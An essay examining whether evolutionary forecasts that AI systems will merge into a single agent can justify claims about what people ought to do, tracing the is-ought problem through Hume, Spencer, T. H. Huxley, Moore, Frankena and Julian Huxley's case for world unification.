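# From evolutionary forecasts of AI unification to claims about what we ought to do

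## The forecast, the recommendation and the gap between them

An evolutionary forecast of AI unification is a prediction that AI systems, with or without humans, will come to act as a single agent, for much the same reason that single cells came to live as parts of animals. Small units of life have joined into larger ones several times in Earth's history. Some biologists and some AI developers think the next such merger will involve machines. A few of them also conclude from the forecast that people should help build a unified AI, or at least accept one when it comes.

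The forecast is a claim about what will happen, and biology alone cannot turn it into a recommendation about what people ought to do. The recommendation also depends on a judgment about what is good or required, which writers on the subject often leave unstated. Anyone who wants to test the recommendation has to identify that judgment first and put it into words.

### Major evolutionary transitions

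In biology, a major evolutionary transition is the joining of once-separate living units into a larger one. *The major evolutionary transitions* (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, 1995) suggested that a series of these events might explain why animals and plants are more complex than single-celled life, and tied the events to changes in how living things store and pass on information. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) uses a narrower definition. It requires that units once able to reproduce alone can now do so only as part of a larger unit, and that conflict inside the larger unit has fallen so low that it makes sense to treat the whole as one organism.

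Complex cells, such as those of animals, plants and fungi, arose when two kinds of simple microbe, an archaeon and a bacterium, formed a partnership and eventually merged. Mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy, are what remains of the bacterium. They cannot live outside the cell, and they depend on genes that now sit in its nucleus. Inheritance probably helped keep the partners from working against each other. If a host passes its bacteria on to its offspring, bacteria that help the host reproduce gain more hosts to live in.

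Animals took another route, in which a fertilised egg divides and the daughter cells stay together, so practically every cell in the body carries the same genes. A liver cell never founds a new animal, but eggs and sperm pass on copies of its genes. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping when rB − C > 0, where C is the helper's reproductive loss, B is the recipient's reproductive gain, and r measures how closely the two are related. Among genetically identical cells r is 1, so selection favours helping whenever the gain exceeds the loss.

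Most cooperation never produces a new individual. West and colleagues divide the transition into two steps, in which a cooperative group forms and then becomes a new individual, and many groups stop after the first. In some slime moulds, for example, cells live alone for many generations and gather into a single body when conditions turn harsh, but some cells cheat by taking the benefits of the group without contributing their share. Humans also fall short, because people do not depend on one another for reproduction in the required way and because human groups are full of conflict.

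Whether humans have undergone a major transition depends on the definition. On the broad definition, a change in how information is stored and transmitted, human language is a plausible major transition. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) makes this point, but adds that the transition has so far produced no separate superorganisms (groups as tightly integrated as an ant colony). People still move freely between overlapping groups. So AI could bring about a major transition in the broad sense, by changing how knowledge accumulates and spreads, without many individuals becoming one, which only the narrow definition implies.

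### Why some people expect AI to unify

The most direct reason for the forecast is an analogy. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a proposal by the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that humans and AI might one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", a whole that natural selection can act on as a unit. The institute compares this with the merger of microbes that gave rise to complex cells, and calls the idea speculative.

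The analogy has a longer history in thinking about human society. *Human societal development* recounts that the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer built much of his sociology on the idea that a society is an organism, and that since the mid-1990s several scientists have suggested that humanity may be turning into a superorganism in the biological sense. If that were right, AI would be joining a process already under way.

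Researchers who build AI have a more practical interest in major transitions. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, want systems that keep inventing new things, and they look to these transitions for a way to get many learning agents to cooperate. In their account, a higher-level unit aligns its parts' incentives with its own by controlling what they experience. They also explain that a clever part is useful to the whole but hard to control, so parts tend to get simpler as the whole forms. Specialised castes of social insects, for example, have smaller brains. This probably matters for anybody who looks forward to humans becoming part of something larger, since the biological record on what happens to the parts is fairly consistent.

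There is also an economic argument for unification that does not depend on biology or any view of how complex cells evolved. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which discusses how AI at about the human level might lead to AI far beyond it, suggests that many AI agents could combine into "group agents", such as fully automated corporations, with aims that differ from their members' aims. Developers might design these deliberately, or they might grow out of ordinary market dealings. If specialised agents turn out to be more efficient, they will need to coordinate, and a group agent may easily emerge from that coordination. However, this argument does not establish that AI would become fully unified, because a hundred competing automated corporations would make a multipolar world, one with several independent centres of power.

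The biological analogy has the same flaw. According to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, natural selection acts on the new whole after a transition, and no longer on its parts one by one. But selection needs a population. Every recorded transition, including those to complex cells and to animals, produced a great many new individuals, which went on to compete, eat each other and sometimes cooperate. A forecast of a single AI at the top therefore needs a further reason why the joining would continue until only one whole is left.

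*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) also starts from the major transitions but reaches nearly the opposite forecast. If AI follows the earlier pattern, they argue, it will be plural, social and intertwined with human life, and the picture of a single enormous mind is almost certainly wrong. Their evidence is mostly about intelligence. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. They report that even a single AI model that reasons step by step does better on hard problems because it produces something like an argument between several points of view.

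This may count only weakly against unification. Evans and colleagues describe each past leap as the arrival of a new "socially aggregated unit of cognition", and they point out that a state or corporation made up of millions of people already acts as a collective agent. Whether a densely connected society of AI systems is one agent or many may depend on where decisions are finally made, and they have no formula for settling that. Still, the disagreement weakens the claim that the forecast follows directly from the history, because competent people have read the same history and disagreed about whether it leads to a society of many agents or to a single one.

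### The argument, written out

With the usual omissions filled in, the reasoning from forecast to advice goes like this:

1. Evolution has repeatedly produced higher-level individuals out of units that once lived separately.
2. AI systems, with or without humans, will follow this pattern and become unified.
3. Some statement about what is good or required holds, such as "a unified AI would be a good thing". (This is the value premise, and it is often unstated.)
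4. So people ought to build a unified AI, or ought to accept one.

The first premise is historically true, but it is weaker than it looks. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith begin by saying that there is no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time, and no evidence that they generally do. Bacteria, for example, are still thriving. The evolutionary thinker John Stewart has built a programme around the question of whether there is nevertheless a long-run trend towards larger cooperative wholes.

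The word "repeatedly" also needs care. Multicellular life evolved many times, but complex cells, as far as anyone can tell, arose only once, and animals may have too. People often infer that such one-off events must have been wildly improbable. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead that some of the steps toward intelligent life had to wait until the Earth's surface environment allowed them, and were fairly likely after that. If complex cells were a fluke, they are poor grounds for expecting another merger. If they were likely once conditions allowed, a forecaster still has to say what the corresponding conditions are for AI and show that they hold.

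The third premise has a further difficulty, because "build" and "accept" are different conclusions and no single value premise supports both. To conclude that people ought to build a unified AI, we need a premise such as "a unified AI would be better than what we would otherwise get, and people ought to bring about the better outcome where they can." The condition "where they can" matters because building is only worth recommending if the builders' efforts change the outcome.

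One can argue for accepting an outcome without claiming that it is good. The argument could instead rest on the premise that people ought not to waste effort resisting what they cannot prevent. A patient with an incurable illness may reasonably stop treatment on those grounds without thinking the illness is good. But "accept" can also mean "approve of", and an argument for approval needs a claim that the outcome is good. A writer can easily argue for acceptance in the first sense and then proceed as though they had established it in the second.

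A claim that unification is inevitable, whatever people now choose, is odd in an argument for building a unified AI. It supports giving up resistance, but it also removes the reason to help. Someone who holds both views can reply that only unification itself is fixed, while its date or character is still open. That position is coherent, but its value premise must then be about the date or character, for example that sooner is better than later, or that a unified AI made with care would be kinder than one that came about by accident. Those claims need their own defence, which the history of cells does not provide.

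### Hume's gap

The general point about missing premises comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In Book III, Part I of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, he complains that writers on morality begin with ordinary statements about God or human affairs that use "is" and "is not", and then suddenly every sentence has an "ought" or "ought not" in it. He calls the change "imperceptible" but of the greatest consequence. Because "ought" expresses a new relation, Hume argues, an author must explain it and give a reason for "what seems altogether inconceivable", namely how it can follow from entirely different relations.

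A few pages earlier in the *Treatise*, Hume gives the example of an oak that drops an acorn, which grows into a sapling that overtops its parent and kills it. He argues that every relation between a murdered parent and the murdering child also holds between the two trees, yet nobody blames the sapling. So the wrongness of the murder cannot consist in those relations alone. The same reasoning applies to praise. In much of evolutionary history, one thing arose from another and displaced it, but that fact doesn't settle whether anyone should be pleased.

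Hume also rejects the idea that virtue is whatever is natural. If "natural" means "not miraculous", vice is as natural as virtue. If it means "usual", heroic virtue is among the least natural things. If it means "not artificial", neither virtue nor vice is natural, since people perform good and bad actions alike by design. G. E. Moore later raised a related objection to defining "good" as some other property, such as "more evolved", and called the mistake the naturalistic fallacy.

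Facts still matter to what people should do, but an argument from facts to advice relies on a further premise, which should be stated. Here, that premise might be that if evolution tends towards something, people ought to promote it. This is not very attractive, because evolution has also tended to produce parasites, and the premise would imply that people ought to promote those too.

Purely factual premises can entail a conclusion containing "ought", although some philosophers have taken Hume's point as a strict law of logic that they never do. The logician A. N. Prior showed this in 1960, with examples that Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, repeats in slightly simplified form. From the fact that tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either it is common there or every New Zealander ought to be shot. The inference is valid because any statement entails "either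 that statement or anything you like". Someone might object that the either-or sentence is not a moral one. But then it could serve as a non-moral premise, and adding the premise that tea-drinking is not common in England would yield the conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The usual reply is that the "ought" in Prior's conclusion is vacuous, meaning that the inference stays valid if "ought to be shot" is replaced with "are hedgehogs". Pigden proves for standard logic that a term absent from the premises can appear in a valid conclusion only in this way, where any other term of the same grammatical type would serve. (The proof treats "ought" as an ordinary predicate. Some logicians treat it as a special logical word, and Pigden argues that they are wrong.) The second inference is no exception, because "ought" already appears in one of its premises. A vacuous "ought" cannot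 help anyone decide what to do, so the counterexample does not help a person arguing from evolution to advice.

### Three questions to ask of each case

Finding the value premise in an argument of this kind doesn't refute the argument, because the premise may be true. We still have to ask whether the forecast is sound, whether the outcome is good, and whether anyone's choice can affect it.

The question about the forecast covers the first two steps of the numbered argument and is a matter of evidence. Whether the outcome is good depends on much more than unity, since a single AI could look after people or ignore them. It also depends on whom the outcome should be good for, because a merger can go well for the whole and leave its parts much reduced. The question about choice depends on who is choosing and what they could change. A government may be able to stop something that one company cannot,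 but the company may still be able to speed it up or change the form it takes.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A well-supported forecast may be of something terrible, and a good outcome may be beyond anyone's power to bring about, which leaves nothing to recommend except perhaps an attitude. Nor does advice always have to wait for a confident forecast. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) considers AI systems that could evolve outside human control. Szathmáry also helped to found the theory of major transitions. The paper openly takes as its value premise the precautionary principle of the Rio Declaration, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, whose criticism the paper answers, agrees that such uncontrolled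 evolution would be a grave threat but thinks the paper overstates how near it is. The two sides therefore disagree about the forecast, not about how bad the outcome would be, and under the precautionary principle even considerable doubt about the forecast would not be enough to justify doing nothing.

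## Herbert Spencer: from social evolution to ethics, and Moore's objection

Herbert Spencer (1820–1903) was an English philosopher who tried to bring biology, psychology, sociology and ethics under one theory of evolution. He thought that societies, like living things, grow larger, more complex and more interdependent, and that more evolved conduct is better. Because of a value premise that he stated openly, he opposed letting society fuse into a single body that comes before its members, even though those two views together seem to support it.

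### A society compared with an animal

Spencer, in *The Social Organism* (1860), starts from the claim that societies grow without anyone manufacturing them. His main example is the division of labour. No ruler ordered Lancashire to make cotton or Sheffield to make cutlery. People pursued their own livings, and the country came to depend on the resulting arrangement so heavily that multitudes would die within a week if it suddenly stopped. In his view, kings and parliaments matter less than they suppose. A ruler may disturb, slow or help the growth of a society, but "the general course of this process is beyond his control". Spencer is therefore claiming that the general course of social growth is inevitable, while leaving some room for choices about its pace.

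Spencer then lists four ways in which societies resemble organisms. They start small and grow, and they gain structure as they grow. Their parts come to depend on one another until none can live without the rest. The whole also outlives its parts, as a nation outlives its citizens. Spencer also finds that, at more than one level, smaller units join to form larger ones. In some relatives of the jellyfish, such as the Portuguese man-of-war, buds that might have become separate animals stay attached and specialise. He compares this with how clans gathered into nations and how England, Wales, Scotland and Ireland fused.

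All of this is evidence of resemblance, which is weaker than evidence of a common cause. A nation and a Portuguese man-of-war may both be made of parts that joined together, but those parts may have joined for different reasons.

Spencer also sees four differences between societies and organisms, but he plays down three of them. Societies have no fixed outward shape, but neither do some simple organisms. A society's members live scattered over the land, but some organisms consist of cells dispersed through jelly. Those members can also move about, but a farmer or manufacturer usually works in the same place for years, and somebody else takes over when he leaves. The fourth difference, which Spencer treats as perhaps the most important, is that in most animals only one special tissue can feel, whereas every member of a society can.

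### Why Spencer put the members first

Spencer bases his political conclusion on this difference. He argues that the other parts of an animal rightly serve its nervous system, because the animal's pleasures and pains occur there. In a society, however, the members keep their own consciousness, and "the community as a whole has no corporate consciousness". So the State exists only for the benefit of its citizens, and nobody may rightly sacrifice their welfare to some supposed benefit of the State.

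Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Societies evolve towards greater size, structure and interdependence, as organisms do.
2. What matters morally is the happiness or misery of whatever can feel. (This is the value premise.)
3. In a society the members can feel and the whole cannot.
4. So the whole ought to serve its members.

The conclusion follows just as well without the first statement. If we replaced the second statement with "what matters is the life of the most highly organised whole", the same biology would support telling citizens to live for the state.

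T. H. Huxley, a biologist and friend of Spencer's, showed that comparing a society to a body could easily support the opposite conclusion. In *Administrative Nihilism* (1871), he defended state education against people who wanted government to do little more than police work, and he named Spencer as their ablest champion. He argued that if the likeness to a body shows what a society ought to be, it counts against their view. The brain rules the rest of the body "with a rod of iron", and a body would not last long if each muscle and gland followed its own interest.

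Huxley chose not to rest his case on this, because it would have justified far more government than he wanted. He thought that something like a contract holds a society together, and that its members keep their independence much as atoms do in a molecule. He added that no higher organism develops by the joining of separate living things. This is true of an animal growing from an egg, but biologists now know that complex cells began with such a merger, so the contrast between societies and organisms is less sharp than he supposed.

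Spencer called his reason for putting citizens first "everlasting", but it depends on who can feel. If a future whole had feelings of its own, then under his premise its happiness would count too. If its parts also stopped feeling, the whole could come first, as he thinks it should in an animal. To apply his premise to a merger of humans and AI, one would have to find out whether the merged whole could feel and whether its members still did.

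Spencer also asserts, without evidence, that the labouring classes have duller feelings than people of high culture. If welfare depends on feeling, this prejudice becomes an excuse for counting some people's welfare less, though Spencer himself gives it very little effect on his conclusion.

### From "more evolved" to "better"

Nineteen years later, in *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Spencer tried to give morality a scientific basis. He believed that religious commands were losing their authority and feared what would happen if nothing took their place.

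Spencer defines conduct as the adjustment of acts to ends and argues that evolution has improved this adjustment. A microscopic infusorian swims at random, and most of its kind starve or get eaten within hours. A cod has to lay a million eggs for two of its young to reach breeding age. An elephant finds food from far off, defends itself and lives long. Spencer measures the improvement by quantity of life, which he calculates by "multiplying its length into its breadth", where breadth is how much living goes on at any one time. For example, an oyster may outlive a cuttlefish, but the cuttlefish does far more in a day.

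So far this concerns only one creature and its young, but a hawk can feed its brood only by killing small birds, which stops them from reaching their own ends. Spencer argues that conduct would be more evolved if each creature could reach its ends without stopping others from reaching theirs, and more evolved still if creatures helped one another. He concludes that conduct can reach the limit of its evolution only in "permanently peaceful societies". The plural matters because he is describing cooperation within and between societies, which does not require them to become one. Spencer allows a society's survival to come before its members' interests while hostile neighbours threaten it, but he expects that priority to end as war dies out.

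Spencer then moves from fact to value. He notes that people call a knife good if it cuts and a mother good if she looks after her children's health, and he concludes that "good" always means well suited to an end. Since evolution makes acts better suited to their ends, he infers that "good" is our name for relatively more evolved conduct.

If Spencer had stopped there, Hume's complaint about the unexplained "ought" would apply to him in full. But he immediately acknowledges that the judgment assumes life is worth living, since a person who thinks life is a misfortune ought to condemn conduct that prolongs it. Spencer claims that optimists and pessimists both judge life by whether it brings more pleasant than painful feeling, and he concludes that "the good is universally the pleasurable".

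This is close to the value premise of the 1860 essay, where Spencer used feeling to decide whether the members or the whole should come first. In the book, he uses it to decide whether the products of evolution are worth having at all. He argues that more evolved conduct is better because it produces more life, and that more life is better because life is pleasant on balance. An opponent can deny that life is pleasant on balance, which is a large factual claim.

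### Huxley: combating the cosmic process

Huxley's lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893) gives some grounds for denying that more evolved means happier. Huxley holds that suffering increases in quantity and intensity as animals become more highly organised, and is greatest in civilised humans. Culture multiplies pleasures, but it also brings regret about the past and anxiety about the future. Huxley does not try to measure the balance, and neither does Spencer when he introduces the test. But if Huxley is even roughly right, this link between evolution and happiness cannot be assumed.

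The lecture is better known for its attack on the "ethics of evolution" in general. Huxley accepts that our moral feelings probably evolved. But our immoral feelings evolved too, so an evolved origin is no reason to prefer the moral ones. He points out that thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do. He also argues that knowing how we came to find things beautiful or good would not make anything more beautiful or better.

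He also blames the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" sounds like "best". Fitness depends on conditions. If the climate cooled enough, the fittest living things might be lichens and microscopic algae, but surviving would not make them better.

Huxley calls the struggle that produced us the "cosmic process." He argues that society progresses by checking this process and replacing it with an "ethical process" that aims to make as many people as possible fit to survive. In his view, ethical progress therefore depends on combating the cosmic process rather than imitating it or running away from it. He thinks the Stoic and Indian traditions of renunciation made the mistake of running away.

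This only partly answers Spencer. Both men admired peace, self-restraint and mutual help, but Spencer regarded them as the latest stage of evolution, while Huxley saw them as resistance to it. Later that month The Spectator objected that the laws of morality are as much a product of evolution as the falcon's beak, so Huxley could only mean "modifying" when he said "combating". Huxley conceded in a note to the published lecture that the ethical process is, strictly speaking, part of evolution.

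The concession does little to weaken Huxley's argument. If evolution includes both cruelty and kindness, people cannot act on either "follow evolution" or "combat evolution" until someone specifies which parts to follow or combat. Huxley's advice needs a value premise just as Spencer's does. He supplies one by saying that people have a paramount duty to use whatever power they have to make things better.

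Spencer and Huxley differ more sharply over how much choice people have. Spencer thinks rulers can slow or help social growth but cannot change its general course. Huxley points to farming, law and the breeding of sheepdogs from wolves as evidence that people already redirect natural processes. He sees no limit to what organised intelligence might change over a period longer than recorded history, but he does not think people can redirect nature for ever, since he expects life on Earth to decline eventually.

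### Moore's open question

The most famous criticism of evolutionary ethics concerns the meaning of "good". In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore compares the word with "yellow". A physicist can find out which light vibrations go with yellow, but those vibrations are not what we mean by the word. Similarly, all good things may share some further property, and Moore thinks ethics should try to discover it. But anyone who thinks that naming this property defines "good" commits what Moore calls the naturalistic fallacy.

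Moore tests a proposed definition by turning it into a question. Suppose somebody says that "good" means "more evolved". We can then ask whether more evolved things are good. If the definition were correct, this would be as pointless as asking whether more evolved things are more evolved. But people who understand every word of the question can disagree about the answer, so Moore concludes that "good" and "more evolved" are different notions.

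The test applies to a wide range of properties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* lists "more evolved" and "more unified" among them. The entry also notes that Henry Sidgwick had already used the argument against Spencer, though only in passing.

Moore has a second argument, which readers often confuse with the first. Pigden, in *Desiring to Desire*, calls it the Barren Tautology Argument and quotes Bertrand Russell's short version. An evolutionist who is asked why we should prefer one thing to another answers that the more evolved is better. But if "better" means "more evolved", the answer amounts to "the more evolved is the more evolved", which is true by definition and so gives nobody a reason to do anything.

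### Was Spencer guilty?

Moore is less sure of his charge against Spencer than his reputation suggests. In *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he admits that the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau would be a clearer example of the naturalistic fallacy than Spencer.

The case against Spencer starts with a passage near the end of his account of how conduct evolved, where he writes that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and more cooperative. He presents this as an implication of evolution, but he has argued only that such conduct is more evolved. Read strictly, he treats being more evolved and being ethically better as the same thing, though Moore finds his language too loose to be sure he means this. In the next chapter, Spencer says that the whole judgment depends on life being pleasant, which makes him look like a hedonist, someone who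 thinks pleasure is the only thing good in itself. For a hedonist, being more evolved can at best be a sign that conduct will produce more pleasure.

Moore then argues that Spencer's hedonism does not show that more evolved conduct is better. Spencer writes as if it were enough that such conduct produces more life and that life contains more pleasure than pain, but a smaller quantity of life can contain a larger surplus of pleasure. Suppose that 100 units of life bring a surplus of one unit of pleasure each, and that 20 units of a more intense life bring ten each. The totals are 100 and 200, so a hedonist has to prefer the smaller quantity of life, which is less evolved by Spencer's measure. If Spencer still prefers the larger quantity, he must value quantity of life for its own sake, and he has not argued for that.

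This objection seems to me stronger than the charge of fallacy, because it holds even if Spencer never confused the meanings of two words.

 It also reaches beyond Spencer, since a larger and more integrated whole might likewise contain more life and less happiness.

Moore adds that evolution, in the sense of a rise from lower to higher, is not a law of nature. Natural selection is a law, because it describes what will happen under given conditions. The rise of complex creatures is a historical event that happened because conditions suited it for a time. Under other conditions, the same law would lead to decline or human extinction.

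Moore does allow some uses of evolution in ethics. A person may judge that evolution has in fact been progress, but that judgment needs separate ethical support and does not show that every product of evolution is an improvement. A person may also treat "more evolved" as a sign of "better", but only after working out what is better. Evolution may also help to show what people can achieve and by what means. Moore accepts this last use without reservation, though he calls it "humble".

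### Frankena, water and H2O

The American philosopher William Frankena objected in *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939) that Moore's charge begs the question. A critic who accuses someone of confusing two properties must first show that there are two, and a person who defines "good" as "more evolved" thinks there is only one. The critic can therefore call the definition a fallacy only after showing on other grounds that it is wrong.

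This is fair against anybody who uses the phrase "naturalistic fallacy" as a complete rebuttal. It is less effective against the open question, which Moore offers as the missing proof that there are two properties. Pigden defends that argument as valid and not question-begging, and looks for the trouble in its premises:

1. For any natural property X, it is an open question whether X things are good.
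2. If two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see this on reflection.
3. The meaning of a descriptive term is the property it stands for, so terms with different meanings stand for different properties.

The first two premises imply that "good" does not mean the same as any natural term. Moore needs the third premise to conclude that goodness itself is not a natural property.

Critics have objected that the second premise would rule out any analysis of a concept that isn't obvious. A correct analysis may take a lot of work to find, and philosophers could never discover one if it had to be obvious already.

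The third premise has fared worse. Pigden credits Bob Durrant with perhaps the first clear statement, in 1970, that Moore relies on it and that it is doubtful. In the standard example, people used the word "water" competently for centuries without knowing what water was made of, and "water" and "H2O" still differ in meaning, yet water is H2O. So a defender of evolutionary ethics could grant that "good" and "more evolved" differ in meaning and still claim that they name the same property.

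*The Semantic Naturalist Fallacy* reports a consensus that Moore's reasoning does not refute every form of moral naturalism, although philosophers often defend his open question as an objection to the narrower view that moral words have natural definitions. Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy* (not Frankena's work of the same title), likewise took Moore to have exposed an inconsistency in some naturalists without disproving naturalism. Like the person in Russell's example, they make a principle true by definition and then offer it as a reason to act.

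The example of water shows only that goodness and being more evolved could be identical. Chemists had evidence that water is H2O, because they could split it into hydrogen and oxygen, and its composition helped to explain how it behaves. Somebody who identifies goodness with being more evolved needs comparable support, and has to deal with cases where something seems more evolved but not better, such as a highly adapted parasite or Moore's larger but less happy quantity of life. More evidence that evolution is heading in some direction would not help, because the dispute is about whether that direction is good.

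Moore himself points out that exposing a bad argument for an ethical principle does not show that the principle is false. Spencer may well be right that a society should serve its members because they are the ones who can feel, and that view does not depend on how societies evolved.

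## Julian Huxley: evolution as a reason for world unification

Julian Huxley (1887–1975) was a British zoologist, a grandson of T. H. Huxley, and the first Director-General of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. He believed that evolution has a direction, that people can use this direction to tell good aims from bad ones, and that it favours uniting the world's cultures and eventually its governments. Unlike Spencer, who only had readers to persuade, Huxley had an organisation to plan, so his case shows what happens when someone tries to base policy on the direction of evolution.

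### The lecture of 1943

Fifty years after his grandfather told an Oxford audience to combat the cosmic process, Huxley gave a lecture in the same series. In that lecture, *Evolutionary ethics*, Huxley (1943) argued that evolution and ethics need not conflict, because human society is a stage of evolution in which moral ideas help determine what happens next.

Huxley began with the feeling of obligation, which he explained using psychoanalysis. A small child loves its mother but also gets angry when she thwarts it. The child represses the anger and feels guilty about it, and Huxley thought this early conflict gives our later sense of right and wrong its absolute quality. This explains why people feel bound by morality but not which actions are right, since a child can learn to feel guilty about almost anything. Custom cannot settle that question either, because moral codes change as societies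 change.

Huxley therefore looked for a standard outside both conscience and custom, and he thought the long-run direction of evolution provided one. He concluded that it is right to realise new possibilities, especially those that people value for their own sake, to respect individuals and help them develop fully, and to build a society that allows further evolution of this kind. He later published his grandfather's lecture and his own together in *Touchstone for ethics, 1893-1943* (Huxley and Huxley, 1947).

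### A philosophy for UNESCO

In 1946 Huxley led the commission preparing for UNESCO's launch. In *UNESCO Its Purpose and Its Philosophy*, Huxley (1946) argued that without a working philosophy the organisation would take up piecemeal projects that might contradict one another. UNESCO could not adopt a particular religion, or choose between capitalism and communism, without driving some members away. He proposed a "scientific world humanism" based on evolution instead.

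The pamphlet divides the history of the universe into three phases. Lifeless matter changes very slowly. Living things change faster, through natural selection, and humans change faster still, because speech lets each generation build on the ideas of the last. Huxley estimates that a major change took about ten thousand years late in the Old Stone Age, a century in historic times and a decade in his own day. Sommer (2020), in *Scientific Humanisms and the Anthropocene*, calls this Huxley's "grand narrative" and describes each move to a new phase as a transition. These transitions are changes in how evolution works, not mergers of the kind that produced complex cells, so Huxley's case for unity does not depend on small units continuing to join into larger individuals.

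Huxley did not think every evolutionary trend was good. The ancestors of horses and elephants became better suited to one way of life, and he considered such specialisation a dead end. He reserved the word "progress" for the few trends that improve an organism all round and leave room for further major change, as happened in early mammals. Progress means more complexity, more control over the environment and greater mental capacities. Among humans it also means a growing understanding and attainment of "intrinsic values", which are things worth having for their own sake. Huxley considered this last feature the most important now. He summed up humanity's destiny as "to realise the maximum progress in the minimum time". John Stewart gives people a similar task in his later programme.

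### One pool of tradition, one government

Huxley thought that this account of progress gave "an unequivocal answer" to the conflict between nationalism and internationalism. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Humans progress faster than other species because they build on a common pool of ideas.
2. A single pool shared by all humanity would work better than several separate or hostile ones.
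3. Only political unification can reliably secure a single pool.
4. People ought to bring about as much progress as possible, as fast as possible. (This is the value premise.)
5. So people ought to work towards world political unity.

Huxley's practical advice was more cautious. He called world political unity "a remote ideal" and admitted it was outside UNESCO's powers. But he wanted UNESCO's educational programme to stress the ultimate need for it and familiarise people with the idea of nations transferring full sovereignty to a world organisation. In the meantime, UNESCO could set up international research centres, libraries and film projects, which would show people that cooperation across borders works.

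Huxley gives weak support for the second and third steps. He lists ten major changes from the previous hundred years, including photography, the germ theory of disease, radio and atomic fission. All of them came from a world of rival sovereign states, and war greatly sped up the practical use of fission. A defender could reply that scientists in those states read one another's work. That is a good argument for sharing knowledge, but it also shows that people can share a great deal of it without a world government.

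Huxley's own theory gives a further reason for doubt. He thought that in human evolution a struggle between ideas increasingly replaces the struggle between organisms, and such a struggle needs a variety of ideas. He wanted to keep the variety of the world's art and culture, but he also wanted humanity eventually to share an outlook and a set of purposes. He did not explain how rival purposes would be considered after that.

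Huxley also argued that only world political unity could be certain to prevent war. This argument depends only on the premise that war is terrible, not on any claim about the direction of evolution. It is probably the better of the two, although civil wars show that living under one government doesn't guarantee peace.

Huxley was inconsistent about how much depends on human choice. Near the end of the pamphlet he says that progress "is not automatic or inevitable, but depends on human choice". On the next page he says that "the inexorable dialectic of evolution" must reconcile the opposing philosophies of East and West in a higher synthesis. He was unsure only whether this would happen before or after another war. We could reconcile the two statements by supposing that the synthesis is certain and that human choice affects only when it happens and how much harm comes first. Since Huxley thought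 another war would set humanity back by centuries, UNESCO would still have good reason to hurry. But he offers no evidence that the synthesis is certain.

Like Spencer, Huxley put individuals before the state. He called a well-developed person the highest product of evolution so far, and he thought this disproved the fascist view that people exist for the state. He also said that individuals are "meaningless in isolation" because they depend on a society's traditions, but he still thought the purpose of improving society was to give individuals richer lives. He therefore did not intend his united world to be a superorganism with people as its cells.

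The same standard of progress led him to recommend eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. *The "good" Eugenicist* (2021) reproduces a passage from the pamphlet describing inherited weakness and disease as a "dead weight" on progress. Huxley accepted that a radical eugenic policy would be politically impossible for many years, but he wanted UNESCO to inform the public about eugenics so that "much that now is unthinkable may at least become thinkable". He opposed attempts at racial purity and wanted to preserve human variety. Still, anyone whose only standard was "maximum progress in the minimum time" would find it hard to object to eugenics in principle. Most people who object rely on another value, such as a person's right to decide whether to have children.

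### Was it UNESCO's view?

UNESCO never adopted the pamphlet as its philosophy, though it nearly gave it official status. Huxley described what happened in his memoirs, part of which UNESCO reprinted in its magazine, the *Courier*, in October 1985. He wrote the text during a two-week break and presented it to the Preparatory Commission, which ordered it to be printed as an official document. Then the historian Sir Ernest Barker, a committed churchman who had quarrelled with Huxley about religion years before, attacked it as atheism disguised as humanism. Barker persuaded the members to circulate it with a statement that it expressed only Huxley's personal views.

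This is Huxley's own recollection, written long afterwards, but he had little reason to invent a defeat. He even concluded that Barker had been right, because basing UNESCO's work on any doctrine would have been unfortunate and a purely humanist tone would have antagonised the major religions.

Communists objected too. The Yugoslav delegate warned that an official international philosophy would lead to "the enslavement of thought" and called the idea "a kind of philosophical esperanto", according to Christopher Osakwe's 1972 book on the Soviet Union in international organisations, quoted in *Julian Huxley, humanism, UNESCO & the USSR* (2010). Osakwe confirms that UNESCO did not adopt Huxley's approach as its official view. Huxley had designed his philosophy to be acceptable to everyone, but both a Christian and a Marxist resisted it, which is some evidence that evolution was a less neutral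 basis than he had hoped.

Later descriptions of the pamphlet often get its status wrong. According to a catalogue entry for Huxley's *A Planetary Utopia* (1991), a set of extracts from the pamphlet, UNESCO refused to publish the text, but the 1946 edition has the Preparatory Commission's name on its title page. The UK National Commission for UNESCO calls the pamphlet a "visionary policy document" on its web page for it and does not mention the disclaimer.

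### Teilhard de Chardin's thinking layer

Huxley admired the French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, and he wrote the introduction to the 1959 English translation of Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*. Teilhard forecast a much closer union than a world government. He believed that matter becomes more conscious as it becomes more complex, and that with human beings a layer of thought, which he called the noosphere, began to spread around the Earth, as a layer of living things had before. Since the Earth is round and its surface limited, a growing population cannot keep spreading out. People press closer together, both physically and in their thinking, and Teilhard expected them to converge on a final point of unity, Omega, which he identified with God.

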